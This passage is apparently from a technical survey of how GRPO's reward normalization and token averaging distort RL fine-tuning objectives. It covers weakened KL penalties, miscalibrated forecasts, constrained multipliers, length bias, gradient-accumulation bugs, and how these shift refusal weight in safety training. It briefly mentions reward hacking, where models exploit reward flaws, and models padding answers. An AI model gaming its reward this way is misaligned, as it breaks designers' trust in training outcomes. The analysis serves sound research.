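Every token in the response gets this value. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, the numerators are zero and the group contributes nothing. Programs add a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

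The division removes all information about the size of the rewards. In a group of two, rewards of 0.90 and 0.91 produce advantages of −1 and +1, and so do rewards of 0 and 1.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the effective objective has a simple form. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. The gradient of p is the average of (r − p)∇log π, and the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). In a very large group, the normalized update therefore averages to

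∇p / √(p(1 − p))

By the chain rule, the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the update is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p). Davis and Recht derive this result, as does *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*.

GRPO weights a small improvement in p by the factor 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a question that the model gets right half the time and about 10 for one that it gets right 1 percent or 99 percent of the time. Real groups are much smaller than the derivation assumes. Davis and Recht also give a formula for finite groups, which the last column of the table applies to groups of 16, with ε = 0.

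| Probability of a correct answer | Weight when maximizing p | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 1 | 3.33 | 2.85 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1 | 10.05 | 3.73 |

With groups of 16 answers, a question that the policy answers correctly 1 percent of the time gets about twice the weight of a question it answers correctly 50 percent of the time, instead of five times the weight. About 85 percent of the groups for the 1 percent question contain no correct answer and have no effect on the policy.

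These weights matter because all prompts share the model's parameters, so a gain on one can cause a loss on another. Under GRPO with very large groups, gaining one percentage point on a question that the model gets right 99 percent of the time makes up for losing about five points on a question at 50 percent. Without the division, it would make up for losing only one. This could be welcome in safety training, because if the model already refuses a harmful request 99 percent of the time, the division puts more weight on removing the last failures. But it also puts more weight on questions that the model almost never gets right, and questions with wrong answer keys are likely to be among them.

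Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would give a function close to the log-odds of a correct answer, and they know of no principle for choosing between the two. They compare this choice to the one between two standard loss functions for classification, which usually produce similar classifiers when there is enough data. The comparison fails when the reward has to be balanced against a KL penalty, as the earlier example with log p showed. It also fails when the outcome that determines the reward is partly random.

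### How normalization weakens the KL penalty

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, looked for the policies that GRPO leaves unchanged. They left out the clip, which has no effect when the old and new policies are the same. For large groups, they found that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, has the same effect as multiplying the penalty's weight, β, by σ. The standard deviation shrinks as the policy concentrates on one answer, so the penalty weakens as the policy moves away from the reference.

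In the two-response example, this feedback removes the limit on drift. Dividing once by 0.5 moves the optimum to 0.881. The standard deviation at that policy is only 0.324, and dividing by 0.324 moves the optimum to 0.956, where the standard deviation is smaller still. With β = 1, each repetition raises p further toward 1, because the marginal gain from raising p, 1/√(p(1 − p)), exceeds the marginal penalty, log(p/(1 − p)), at every value of p. The optimal policy therefore always chooses the better response, even though that policy scores lower than no training under the stated objective.

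The policy can settle at a probability below 1 for the better answer only if β is above about 1.51. With β = 2, a policy that starts at the reference settles at 0.765, compared with 0.622 if the rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation. A policy that gets past 0.986 still moves to 1. Vojnovic and Yun also find that with the reverse KL penalty, large groups and a small β, the optimal policy gives the better of two answers a probability of 1.

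That calculation uses the reverse penalty in the stated objective. GRPO's published penalty has the gradient of the forward KL divergence at these stationary policies, and this leads to a different formula:

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) / (1 − A(y)/β)

Here A(y) is the expected advantage of response y in a group drawn from π. The formula replaces the exponential factor exp(r/β) in the KL-regularized optimum. Because A depends on π, the equation has π on both sides and must be solved for it. Vojnovic and Yun also point out that the denominator must be positive, so any response with nonzero probability has an expected advantage below β.

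Group size affects the optimal policy as well as the amount of computation. With two possible answers, the optimum can be calculated exactly. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and β = 1, the better answer gets a probability of 0.707 with groups of two and 0.854 with very large groups.

GRPO differs most from the exponential formula when the rewards are close together. Vojnovic and Yun give 0.04 as the default β in TRL. With that β and a reference policy that gives two answers equal probability, the exponential formula gives the better answer a probability of 0.56 when the reward gap is 0.01 and nearly 1 when the gap is 1. GRPO with large groups gives it 0.9996 in both cases, as long as the gap is much larger than ε. It also gives the better answer a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), or 0.998, however unlikely that answer was under the reference, provided its probability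 was not zero. GRPO would therefore push the policy as far when a reward model scores one harmless phrasing slightly above another as when it scores a refusal far above dangerous instructions.

Some programs subtract the KL cost from each response's reward before normalizing. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proves that this changes the objective again, because the arcsine is not linear, so the reward and the penalty no longer simply add. When every response in a group is correct, for example, the rewards differ only by β times each response's KL cost. Dividing by their standard deviation cancels β, so reducing β a hundredfold would barely change the update. The paper recommends computing the advantage from the reward alone and adding the KL term afterward.

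### Overconfident forecasts

So far the reward has been a fixed property of each response. When it also depends on chance, as in forecasting, the division can move the optimum even without a KL penalty. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability that an event would happen. The reward was the log-likelihood of the outcome, so a forecast of f received log f if the event happened and log(1 − f) if it didn't. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability. Maximizing the stated objective should therefore produce calibrated forecasts.

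The smallest experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. In place of a language model, it used a table of adjustable parameters that chose one of 99 forecasts, from 1 to 99 percent, for each category. A realistic test used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, trained on results from a large laboratory experiment. Given a gene and a set of marker genes, the model had to state the probability that suppressing the first gene would strongly affect the cell trait that the markers describe.

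They compared GRPO with PPO, with a version of GRPO that only subtracts the group mean from each reward, and with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. They measured calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Accuracy, artificial data | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
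|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

On the artificial data, the model trained with GRPO forecast 99 percent for every category with a true probability above one half and 1 percent for every category below it. Accuracy stayed the same because it depends only on which side of 50 percent a forecast falls, but the model became worse at ranking events by likelihood. The chance that it rated a random event that happened above one that didn't was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the other methods. On the gene data, the figures were 0.69 and 0.72. An operator using such forecasts to decide which of several risks to deal with first would lose the distinctions between them.

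Bereket and Leskovec ruled out PPO's clip as the cause of GRPO's overconfidence. On the artificial data, GRPO was just as overconfident with one update per batch, when the clip has no effect, as with ten updates and a very tight clip. The other methods stayed calibrated in all of these settings.

The explanation is that all the forecasts in a group face the same outcome. The program therefore divides by one standard deviation, σ₁, when the event happens and by another, σ₀, when it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the expected advantage of a forecast f is approximately

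p (log f − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(log(1 − f) − μ₀)/σ₀

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the policy's average scores under the two outcomes. Without the two divisors, this would be the true advantage.

Suppose the event has a true probability of 0.7 and the group contains forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, the scores are −0.51, −0.36 and −0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.12. If it doesn't, they are −0.92, −1.20 and −1.61, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for confidence. The two outcomes get the same relative weights as they would without the division if the event's true probability were 0.85.

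As the policy moves toward its target, the target moves further away. When the forecasts cluster around a value f, the ratio σ₀/σ₁ is close to f/(1 − f), so the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the policy's current odds. If the true probability is 0.70 and the policy starts by forecasting 0.70, the target is 0.84. When the policy reaches 0.84, the target becomes 0.93, and then 0.97. Only a true probability of exactly one half produces no drift, which fits the sharp split in the artificial data.

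The policies that Bereket and Leskovec simulated show the same progression. The normalized advantages were accurate when the policy spread its forecasts evenly, biased toward overconfidence when the forecasts clustered around the truth, and more biased when the policy was already overconfident. They found a similar pattern for the Brier score, which uses squared error instead of the logarithm, and suspected that it holds for strictly proper rules in general. It does hold for smooth rules when forecasts are tightly clustered, because an honest forecast can be optimal at every f only if the slopes of the two scores are in the ratio f/(1 − f), and the argument depends only on that ratio.

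The gene experiment is less alarming in practice because the GRPO run's reward on held-out data began to fall early in training. The researchers chose the checkpoint with the best held-out reward for the other three methods, but evaluated GRPO at the same late step to see where it would end up. A programmer who tracked the original, undivided reward on held-out questions would have seen the decline and could have stopped sooner, though accuracy would have given much less warning.

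### More than two outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search dated news articles and forecast events from Polymarket, a prediction market. Let q(k) be the probability of outcome k given the evidence that the model has gathered, and let σ_k be the standard deviation of the policy's scores when outcome k occurs. In large groups, the normalized update favors the forecast

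q̃(k) ∝ q(k)/(σ_k + ε)

This equals q only if the standard deviation is the same for every outcome.

If likelier outcomes also have smaller standard deviations, the target is overconfident, meaning sharper than the true distribution. In other cases it can be flatter or move probability from one outcome to another. If the forecasts for the event with a true probability of 0.7 were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the target would be 0.49. This target would still pull the policy upward, but toward a forecast that is too cautious. The target moves with the policy, and Ye and colleagues note that the formula therefore doesn't describe a single objective for the whole of training.

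In their own runs, the division made forecasts too sharp. They trained the model with and without it under each of two rewards, the Brier score and the log score, and compared the results after 39 steps. A lower Brier score is better, and 2 is the worst possible.

| Training reward | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it | Invalid outputs with the division | Invalid outputs without it |
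|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

Invalid outputs received the worst possible score, and they account for about half of the gap between the two runs with the Brier reward. The two log-score runs are cleaner evidence because they had almost equal numbers of invalid outputs and a similar gap. The untrained model scored 0.731 on the same benchmark, so both runs with the division ended up worse than they started. The accuracy of the model's top choice didn't differ significantly in either comparison.

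### Safety constraints

Designers often want to maximize a reward while keeping some kind of violation rare. Let R be the reward of a response, let C be 1 if the response violates the rule and 0 otherwise, and let d be the violation rate that the designer will tolerate. The Lagrangian combines them:

L = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

The program trains the policy to increase L while adjusting the multiplier λ, raising it when the violation rate is above d and lowering it when the rate is below d. The designer can then state an acceptable rate instead of guessing how heavily to penalize violations.

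Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, examined what happens to the multipliers under GRPO. They use weights that add up to one, so the combined signal is S = λ_R·R − λ_C·C. The obvious program computes S for each response and then normalizes it within the group. If Z_R and Z_C are the reward and the cost after each has been normalized separately, the resulting advantage is

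A = (λ_R σ_R/σ_S) Z_R − (λ_C σ_C/σ_S) Z_C

where σ_R, σ_C and σ_S are the standard deviations within the group. The program has in effect multiplied each multiplier by the ratio of its component's standard deviation to that of the combined signal.

Suppose that both multipliers are 0.5, σ_R is 0.5, and σ_C is 0.1, which corresponds to a violation rate of about 1 percent. If the reward and the cost are uncorrelated, σ_S is √(0.25² + 0.05²), or 0.255. The effective weights are then about 0.98 on the normalized reward and 0.20 on the normalized cost.

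Within a single group, the problem is less serious than those two numbers make it look, because the program divides the whole signal by one number and the update still points in the direction that the Lagrangian prescribes. When violations are rare, the cost varies little, so it has only a small part in the update even under the Lagrangian itself. The distortion arises because σ_S differs from group to group. The multipliers have no influence in groups where only the cost or only the reward varies. If all responses earn the same reward and one breaks the rule, σ_S equals λ_C σ_C, so the effective weight on the cost is exactly 1, even if λ_C is 0.01. If no response breaks the rule, the effective weight on the reward is 1, even if the program has lowered λ_R almost to zero.

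Girgis and colleagues therefore normalize the reward and the cost separately and apply the multipliers afterward:

A = λ_R Z_R − λ_C Z_C

They compared this with combined normalization in three settings. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, and each type of violation was allowed at a rate of up to 1 percent. Combined normalization pushed both violation rates almost to zero early in training, even though the learned multipliers were small, and its results varied more between runs. With separate normalization, the violation rates rose toward 1 percent and the agent reached the goal more reliably. When they fixed the weights by hand instead of learning them, a lava weight of only 0.01 made the agent trained with combined normalization avoid lava almost completely.

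In a driving experiment, combined normalization had the opposite effect. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path, with targets of 99 percent for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the correct direction. Under combined normalization, the multiplier for the drivable area rose nearly to its maximum, but compliance during training never reached the target. Progress along the route kept improving for a long time, even though the weight on progress was close to zero. On real test scenes, drivable-area compliance was 88.7 percent with combined normalization and 92.8 percent with separate normalization. On harder synthetic scenes, the figures were 78.4 and 83.0 percent.

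Groups in which only one component varies can explain both results. In the grid world, groups whose members differed only in their violations would have led the program to enforce the rules at full strength, regardless of the multiplier. In the driving test, groups in which every path stayed on the road would have led it to reward progress at full strength. The same program was too strict in the grid world and too lax in the driving test, so its errors do not always favor safety.

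The third setting was grade-school mathematics, where the reward favored short answers and correctness was one of the constraints. The table shows the share of correct answers for three sizes of Qwen2.5. GDPO is a related method that also normalizes each reward separately. The last column shows PPO with a Lagrangian and a learned critic.

| Model size | Combined normalization | Separate normalization | GDPO | PPO with a Lagrangian |
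|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.640 | 0.712 | 0.629 | 0.604 |
| 3 billion | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.770 | 0.642 |
| 7 billion | 0.731 | 0.887 | 0.768 | 0.891 |

The largest model was supposed to answer 95 percent of questions correctly. Girgis and colleagues report that every method met its threshold on the training questions, so the 73.1 percent in the table shows that the model did not perform as well on new ones. Its answers averaged 120 tokens with combined normalization and 257 with separate normalization. If every answer in a group is correct, combined normalization rewards brevity at full strength, regardless of the weight assigned to brevity.

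Normalizing the reward and cost separately also changes the objective, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked case above, dividing the reward by 0.5 and the cost by 0.1 makes the penalty for a violation five times as large, relative to the reward, as the multipliers specify. For a right-or-wrong reward and a yes-or-no violation, the arcsine derivation applies to each part, so in large groups the program would follow the gradient of λ_R·2 arcsin(√p) − λ_C·2 arcsin(√v) for each prompt, where v is the violation rate. The penalty for a violation rises as violations become rarer. However, the tolerated rate d keeps its meaning because the program updates the multipliers from the raw violation rate. Unlike a fixed weight, an adjustable multiplier can compensate for a penalty of the wrong size.

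The experiments don't show that dividing is necessary. They don't include a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, which is the change that restored calibration in the forecasting experiments. The closest comparison is PPO with a Lagrangian, which doesn't normalize within groups. On real test scenes, it avoided at-fault collisions more often than the new method (98.6 against 95.7 percent) but stayed within the drivable area less often (89.1 against 92.8 percent).

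### Several rewards with fixed weights

The same problem arises when a designer adds up several rewards with fixed weights. A reward that varies a lot can dominate the sum, and the model can neglect the rest. According to Girgis and colleagues, MO-GRPO (2025) normalizes each reward separately so that rewards with different variances have equal influence. This is meant to reduce reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the reward. GDPO (2026) also normalizes each reward separately, but stresses how hard it is to choose weights that reflect real priorities. It suggests activating some rewards only after a more important score has passed a minimum. For example, a model would earn no credit for brevity until it got the answer right.

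Giving rewards equal influence is a choice about what to optimize. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and tone scores have one of 0.01, separate normalization makes a given difference in tone count 50 times as much, relative to helpfulness, as the designer's weights specify. The mathematics results also suggest that separate normalization alone isn't enough. Both GDPO and the constrained method use it, but at 7 billion parameters GDPO scored 0.768, while the constrained method, which also adjusts its multipliers during training, scored 0.887.

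*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the approach to robotics. It describes a system that trains a robot arm inside a learned video simulation, with one network estimating task progress and another estimating the risk of hitting an obstacle. The system normalizes the two signals separately before applying the multiplier. On its main benchmark, it completed tasks without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the strongest alternative, but it differed from the alternatives in many other ways, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of normalization. Normalizing the risk signal separately can also amplify noise. If all 16 simulated attempts are nearly safe, with estimated risks between 0.010 and 0.012, dividing by the standard deviation gives these small differences as much weight as large ones would get, even though they may be estimation noise.

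### The case for dividing

The main argument for normalization is stability. After the division, the squared advantages in each group average 1, apart from the effect of ε and of groups with identical rewards. A programmer can then use one learning rate for a reward model whose scores range from −7 to 1 and for a checker that returns 0 or 1. A prompt with unusually spread-out rewards also can't dominate a batch. Statisticians take the arcsine of the square root of an observed proportion for a similar reason, since the variance of the result is nearly the same whatever the true proportion is.

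PPO's reward scaling mattered a great deal in the robot experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, so the concern about step size is real. But that scaling used one running standard deviation for all situations, which is much closer to a constant than GRPO's separate divisor for every group. Training worked well without division in the forecasting experiments of Bereket and Leskovec and of Ye and colleagues, but their rewards had a known and limited range, which a learned reward model may not have.

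Dividing rewards by one standard deviation for the whole batch keeps most of the benefit. All prompts and outcomes then share the same divisor, so their relative weights stay as the designer stated them. The divisor still changes as the policy improves, which changes the effective β. Dividing the KL term by the same number keeps the effective β constant because it rescales the whole objective. In the two-response example, the optimum then stays at 0.731.

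## How the loss is averaged over tokens and batches

After dividing by the spread of the rewards to get each token's advantage, a training program adds up the losses on all the tokens and divides by some count. This second divisor determines how much each token matters relative to the others, so the choice of divisor affects the objective.

### Three averages

Let a group contain G responses, let L_i be the number of tokens in response i, and let ℓ(i, t) be the loss on its t-th token. Three averages are common:

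- per response, then over responses: (1/G) Σ_i (1/L_i) Σ_t ℓ(i, t)
- over all tokens: Σ_i Σ_t ℓ(i, t) / Σ_i L_i
- by a fixed constant C: (1/(G·C)) Σ_i Σ_t ℓ(i, t)

GRPO originally used the first. DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two variants from March 2025, use the second and third respectively. The table shows the weights for a group of two responses, with C = 2,000.

| Average | Token in a 100-token response | Token in a 900-token response | Short response's share of the total weight |
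|---|---|---|---|
| Per response | 1/200 | 1/1,800 | 50% |
| All tokens | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 10% |
| Fixed constant | 1/4,000 | 1/4,000 | 10% |

Within one group, averaging over all tokens and dividing by a constant differ only in scale, but across prompts they give tokens different relative weights. If both responses were twice as long, each token's weight would halve under the all-token average but stay at 1/4,000 with the constant.

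If the stated objective is the expected reward, only dividing the loss by a constant follows it exactly. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the policy gradient multiplies the gradient of that sum by the advantage. This product isn't divided by the response's length, and a constant divisor changes only the size of the step.

### The length bias in GRPO

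*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out how averaging the loss within each response affects training. Short correct responses get a larger push per token than long ones, which favors brevity, but long wrong responses get a smaller penalty per token than short ones. With an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token wrong answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token one.

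The division also means that subtracting the average reward no longer leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Under the policy, ∇ log π averages to zero, but ∇ log π divided by length averages to ∇E[1/L], which generally isn't zero. If p is the probability of a correct answer, and leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the update in a large group averages to

∇E[r/L] − p ∇E[1/L]

The second term pushes toward longer responses, more strongly as the model becomes more accurate. Because p changes during training, the combination is in general not the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas found the same defect in programs that omit the discount factor.

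Dividing by length can even make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose a policy chooses among a correct answer of 1,000 tokens, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and a wrong answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 1/3 and its own adjustable score. The correct gradient lowers the probability of both wrong answers equally. With the length division, the short wrong answer receives nearly all of the penalty, and the probability it loses goes to both long answers. The long wrong answer then gains probability at two-fifths the rate of the correct one. In a real model the responses share parameters, so the effect will be less clear-cut.

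Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). Under both, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, and the model remained about as accurate. A Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining showed a similar difference in length. Because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the division by length.

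DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning on demonstrations, wrote increasingly long responses during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may account for some of the growth, but their own measurements suggest that it isn't the main cause. From the base model to R1-Zero, the average length of correct responses rose from 621 to 4,965, and that of incorrect responses from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, whereas the bias should have lengthened incorrect responses more, because it weakens the penalty on long ones. The comparison is rough because the two models fail on different questions and the averages leave out truncated responses.

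Other experiments provide partial evidence for the bias. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a supervised method trained on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than one trained on correct responses alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only incorrect ones, then repeated the comparison with the unbiased loss. The performance trends stayed the same, so the length division doesn't explain every difference between the two kinds of training.

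Some designers want this preference. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to the methods in its TRL library, describes a reward that gives correct answers more credit for being short and penalizes wrong answers less for being long, to preserve exploration. It is paired with a repetition penalty because models otherwise learn to pad their answers. GRPO's averaging creates a similar incentive, but an explicit reward lets designers see the incentive, adjust it and guard against its side effects.

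The bias is older than GRPO. PPO's published objective doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined do, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, which packs text into blocks of a fixed length. Dividing by length there only scales the loss by a constant, but it introduces a bias when responses vary in length.

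### DAPO's average over all tokens

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces the per-response average with an average over all tokens for related reasons. The per-response average gives every response the same total weight, so the model learns too little from the individual steps of a long, good solution. Very long responses also often contained gibberish and repetition, which the per-response average penalized too weakly, so the randomness and length of responses grew too much. Under the token average, a pattern that raises or lowers the reward is encouraged or discouraged equally in short and long responses.

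The gain in accuracy was small. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B and added their techniques one after another, which raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, from 30 to 50 percent. The new average raised it from 41 to 42 percent. They say its main benefits were steadier training and healthier growth in response length. They had already added two measures against overlong responses, so there may have been less for the new average to correct.

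DAPO's formula still depends on length because it divides by the number of tokens in each prompt's group. If one prompt draws responses of 10,000 tokens on average and another draws responses of 1,000, each token for the first prompt gets a tenth of the weight of a token for the second. Questions that need long reasoning therefore count for less than the expected reward implies. Later papers such as *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) adopt the formula. The latter describes it as making each token contribute equally, which is true only within a group.

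The versions are easy to mix up, as a pull request to TRL shows. According to the pull request, the library's "dapo" setting divided the loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which gave long responses too much weight. It proposes using the per-prompt average from the DAPO paper instead. The proposed code reproduces DAPO more faithfully, but the existing code comes closer to maximizing expected reward because all prompts in a batch share one divisor.

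### Sums and averages in preference losses

DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its loss compares how much more likely each response is under the policy than under the reference, and it calculates each response's log-probability by summing over the tokens. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024), a paper from the AI company Cohere, points out that these sums depend on response length, while supervised training usually averages over tokens. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation lists a standard loss that uses the sum and a variant that divides by the number of tokens.

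Here, dividing by response length does more than reweight tokens, because the loss is not linear in the log-probabilities. If each token in a 200-token response is 1 percent more likely than under the reference, the log-ratios sum to about 2 but average about 0.01. IPO, a related loss, pulls the difference between the two responses' log-ratios toward a fixed target of 1/(2β), which is 5 nats when β = 0.1. If the program uses sums, this is the gap between the two whole responses. If it uses averages and both responses have 200 tokens, the same target implies a gap of 1,000 nats, so the same β specifies a very different amount of drift from the reference.

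### The mean of means

Even after a designer chooses the all-token average, the program may compute something else. A large batch often doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so the program splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and sums the gradients to make one update. This method, called gradient accumulation, is supposed to give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

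Suppose a batch is split into two micro-batches, one with 10 response tokens and the other with 90. In an all-token average, each token should have a weight of 1/100. But if the program averages within each micro-batch and then averages the two results, each token in the first has a weight of 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20, nine times the weight of each token in the second, 1/2 × 1/90 = 1/180. With this error, shrinking the micro-batches to save memory changes the objective, and when each micro-batch holds a single response, the all-token average becomes the per-response average.

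*Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by Unsloth, which develops a fine-tuning library, traces the first report of the problem to 2021. Unsloth kept the total batch at 16 examples and varied how many it processed at a time. More accumulation steps always gave a higher training loss. Accumulating in higher precision made no difference, which counted against the popular theory that rounding errors were the cause. Removing the denominator from the loss made all the curves match, which identified the averaging as the cause. The error also affected the trained weights. Their distance from the weights produced by full-batch training grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of steps increased, while rounding alone accounted for 0.0068.

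The faulty average can make the reported loss too high or too low. If the loss per token is 2 in the 10-token micro-batch and 1 in the 90-token one, the faulty average is 1.5 and the correct one is 1.1. If the losses are swapped, the faulty average is still 1.5, but the correct one is 1.9. Unsloth's proof that accumulation raises the loss assumes that every sequence has the same total loss, which makes the loss per token higher in short sequences.

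In pretraining, averaging the mean losses of the micro-batches gives the correct mean over all tokens, because packed blocks give every micro-batch the same number of tokens. In fine-tuning, responses vary in length and the loss usually ignores the prompt, so the number of tokens included in the loss differs between micro-batches at almost every step, and the average of their means is wrong. The same error occurs across GPUs when each one averages over its own tokens before the program combines the results. Counting the tokens in the entire batch first and dividing each micro-batch's summed loss by that total corrects the error.

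Hugging Face began correcting its training code in October 2024, but the new code also needed a correction. In May 2026, transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* repaired a token count that was too high. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the code now counts only the tokens that the model has to predict. An inflated count is a milder fault than the mean of means, because all tokens still share one divisor and keep their relative weights. The mean of means can persist in reinforcement learning. According to the Hugging Face guide to TRL, under gradient accumulation the library averages over the tokens in each batch but not over the accumulated batch.

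### Two bugs and a set of overturned comparisons

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of the effect of such errors. Reasoning models are usually trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. Several recent papers had reported better results from mixed-policy methods, which combine the two in a single stage. Limozin and colleagues found that faulty code had weakened the SFT baseline in a number of these comparisons.

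One bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training on many GPUs. To save GPU memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer in CPU memory and copy the gradients there. A change in September 2024 put the copying step in a branch of the code that ran only for the first micro-batch. The GPU still accumulated the gradients of later micro-batches correctly, but those gradients never reached the optimizer. The bug affected any framework, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, that used this feature with certain DeepSpeed settings.

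The other bug was the mean of means, in OpenRLHF's supervised training code. Llama-Factory and early versions of verl had it as well.

The OpenRLHF bug changes the objective by weighting tokens differently, while the DeepSpeed bug discards data. If the examples come in random order, the first micro-batch is a fair sample of the batch, so the update still points in the right direction on average. However, the update is noisier and smaller, and the model learns from only a fraction of the examples.

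To separate the effects, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They trained each version three times and also ran verl, a separately written framework that doesn't use DeepSpeed. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark, with standard deviations across the runs.

| Training code | Average score | AIME 2024 |
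|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 | 25.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 | 28.7 |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 | 35.1 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 | 34.9 |
| verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 | 33.6 |

The DeepSpeed bug, which did not change the objective, reduced performance by about five points. The averaging bug reduced it by less than one, a difference that could be chance with three runs per version. Fixing the averaging bug had a clearer effect on the training curve, removing much of the loss's variability. The bug may also have done less harm here than it would with other training data. All the examples were long solutions from the same model, averaging about 4,200 tokens, so their lengths probably varied less than those in a mixture of brief refusals and long explanations.

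With correct code, the usual two-stage method scored higher than the mixed-policy methods. In the next table, the scores for LUFFY and ReLIFT come from new runs by Limozin and colleagues, and those for the other mixed-policy methods come from the original papers. The Qwen column averages six mathematics benchmarks and the Llama column averages five.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Problem with the original SFT baseline |
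|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 33.9 | |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 | |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 14.4 | Both bugs |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 15.6 | Probably both bugs, through Llama-Factory |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 | Copied from LUFFY |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 | Setup not described |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 | Learning rate ten times lower |

The LUFFY paper reports 50.1 on the Qwen benchmarks, which is below corrected SFT alone. The DeepSpeed bug didn't affect the mixed-policy methods because they ran in verl, so it lowered only the SFT scores in each comparison. SRFT's advantage came from weak settings in its SFT baseline rather than from the bug, and better settings cut its lead from 7.6 points to 2.1 on the benchmarks in the first table.

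Mixing the signals may still be useful despite the correction. On three tests of science and general knowledge, SRFT's published average was 62.5, against 59.9 for the two-stage method. A mixed-policy stage might also help a model that has already had proper SFT, but none of the papers tested this.

### Consequences for safety training

None of these experiments tested refusals, honesty or any other safety behavior. The arithmetic of the weights is the same for any text, so it certainly carries over to safety training, but the consequences for behavior are inferences.

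Refusals are usually short, so the choice of average strongly affects their weight in the loss. Suppose a 20-token refusal and a 780-token helpful answer fall in separate micro-batches. The mean of means gives the refusal half of the total weight, while the correct all-token average gives it 2.5 percent. A team that chose its mixture of refusals and helpful answers while using the faulty code might find that fixing the bug weakens refusals. Moving to a GPU with more memory, and so to larger micro-batches, could have the same effect. The per-response average would keep the refusal's weight at one half, so a designer could reasonably choose it for supervised safety data.

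In reinforcement learning, the same averaging over a reply's tokens weakens the penalty on each token of a long harmful reply. If two harmful replies have the same negative advantage, a 1,000-token reply with detailed instructions gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a 100-token reply, although the longer one may well be more dangerous.

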